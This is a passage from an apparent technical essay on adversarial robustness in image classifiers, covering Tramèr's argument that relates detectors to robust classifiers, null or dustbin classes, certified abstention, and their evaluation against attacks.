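1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on an image of a 4 up to distance ε. It then labels the original "4", and it either labels any other image within ε "4" or rejects it. An attacker changes the original by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the label must be "4". If it rejects the altered image, the search looks within ε/2 of that image for one the detector accepts. The search is certain to succeed because the original is within that distance. It may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must also be "4".

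Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

An extreme null class makes the factor of two easy to see. Imagine a detector that accepts only exact copies of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and rejects everything else. To get a wrong label for one of these photographs, an attacker has to turn it into a training photograph of another class, at least 54/255 away. The detector is therefore perfectly robust on these photographs at any smaller budget. Tramèr's construction turns it into what is essentially the nearest-image classifier from Yang's proof, which is right for changes of up to about 27/255. (The detector would of course be useless in practice, because it rejects every new photograph.)

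The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If a 4 is altered by up to ε and the classifier labels it "9", the point halfway between the altered image and the original is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point "4" because it withstands changes of that size to the original, so the detector rejects the altered image.

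### What declining can be worth

Wang and colleagues' baseline network gives an idea of how much this reverse construction could achieve. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 63.90% at 4/255 and 46.74% at 8/255. If these figures are accurate, checking the surroundings of every input would give it a robust accuracy with detection of 63.90% at 8/255, 17 points more than it gets without the option to decline. However, the check would also reject unaltered photographs that lie too close to a boundary, so the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall from 82.92% to 63.90%.

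Letting a classifier decline inputs therefore helps, but how much depends on how robust the classifier already is. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no robust accuracy. If adding a null class gave it 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, the result could be converted into a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, after years of work on adversarial training. It would be surprising if training a null class on noise images or unrelated photographs did better.

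Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at a total distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Grosse's extra class was also among the 12. Its reported accuracy of at least 98% on MNIST at ε = 0.5 implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 0.25, where the best had 94%. Most of these detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

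Roos's results at the largest values of ε also can't hold against an informed attacker, because the attacker could replace a 4 with a clean 9, which his models would accept.

The main weakness of Tramèr's argument is that nobody can run the classifier he constructs, because it has to search for an accepted image near the input, which is intractable for a deep network. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector, even if no fast classifier is equally good.

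Tramèr responds that robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones. His construction needs no additional training data, and he knows of no method that turns extra computation into more robustness. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on experience with existing methods and could be wrong.

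The certified results closely match Tramèr's prediction, since the abstaining network's two figures are within two points of the other classifier's at half the budget. He discounts this agreement somewhat because extra computation can clearly improve certificates, for example by checking every point within the budget.

The theorem's limit also applies only to small changes to images that the network has to recognise. It does not cover inputs far from real images, so it gives no reason to doubt that a null class could correctly reject all static and every photograph of a bus.

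### Bad null samples or a wrong diagnosis

Someone who accepts Roos's diagnosis can reply that these defences failed because their null samples left gaps. On this view, the empty regions near real images do cause adversarial examples, and nobody has yet filled them properly.

Abbasi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks with an extra "dustbin" class, filling it with house numbers from SVHN for one network and CIFAR-100 photographs for the other. The network trained on house numbers rejected 99.9% of new house numbers, but none of the photographs of rooms and buildings in the LSUN collection, and at most 7% of the images from any of the five transfer attacks. The other network rejected between 13% and 41% of the attacked images, depending on the attack.

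They suggest choosing outside images that an ordinary network spreads evenly over all its classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned most of the house numbers to only five classes, so the dustbin class took little input space from the other five. The same extra output worked much better with better samples, which supports the reply.

But even samples that met this standard left large gaps. Abbasi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with a dustbin class of reduced ImageNet photographs, which they considered representative. It rejected 99.99% of the LSUN images but only 16.3% of the house numbers. Since the dustbin missed so many house numbers, it probably doesn't cover the narrow regions around each photograph where attackers search.

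Grosse's defence is harder to explain with this reply, because its null samples *were* in those spaces. The extra class contained an adversarial example for every training digit, and Carlini and Wagner's version used a strong attack to produce them. The new network learned to reject those examples, but the next attack found others only slightly farther from the digits. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, one null sample near each digit covers very few of the directions an attack can take.

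The obvious next step is to attack the new network, add the resulting images to the null class and repeat, with each attack designed to avoid that class. This could work, but it is adversarial training with a more lenient target, since the network may classify an attacked 4 as either "4" or "null". Any improvement over an ordinary network would be due at least partly to the adversarial training. A fair comparison would need a network with the same adversarial training but no null class.

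DUCAT trains its dummy classes on fresh attacks throughout, but it may not be a test of this approach, because Wang and colleagues' formula for those attacks includes nothing to make them avoid the dummy classes. The network may therefore have trained on few images of the kind that Yu and colleagues used against it, so poor coverage could explain this failure as well.

Certified abstention comes closest to removing the coverage problem, because the proof for each certified image covers every possible change within the budget. Even so, abstaining raised the share of images certified at 8/255 by only four percentage points. Certified training gives fairly low accuracy with or without an abstain class, which may hide a larger benefit, so the reply can still be defended.

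The reply can be used to explain any failure after the fact. It is testable only if it implies a prediction, for instance that attackers who know about the null class will need larger changes as its samples cover more of the space around real images. Abbasi and colleagues' comparison of house numbers with CIFAR-100 photographs would be a good design for such a test, but they used only transfer attacks.

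A positive result would also support only part of Roos's diagnosis. It would show that the labels assigned to inputs very close to real images matter, but not that those labels are wrong because the classifier lacks a "none" output. Tramèr's reverse construction gets its rejections from a classifier that assigns every input to one of the ordinary classes.
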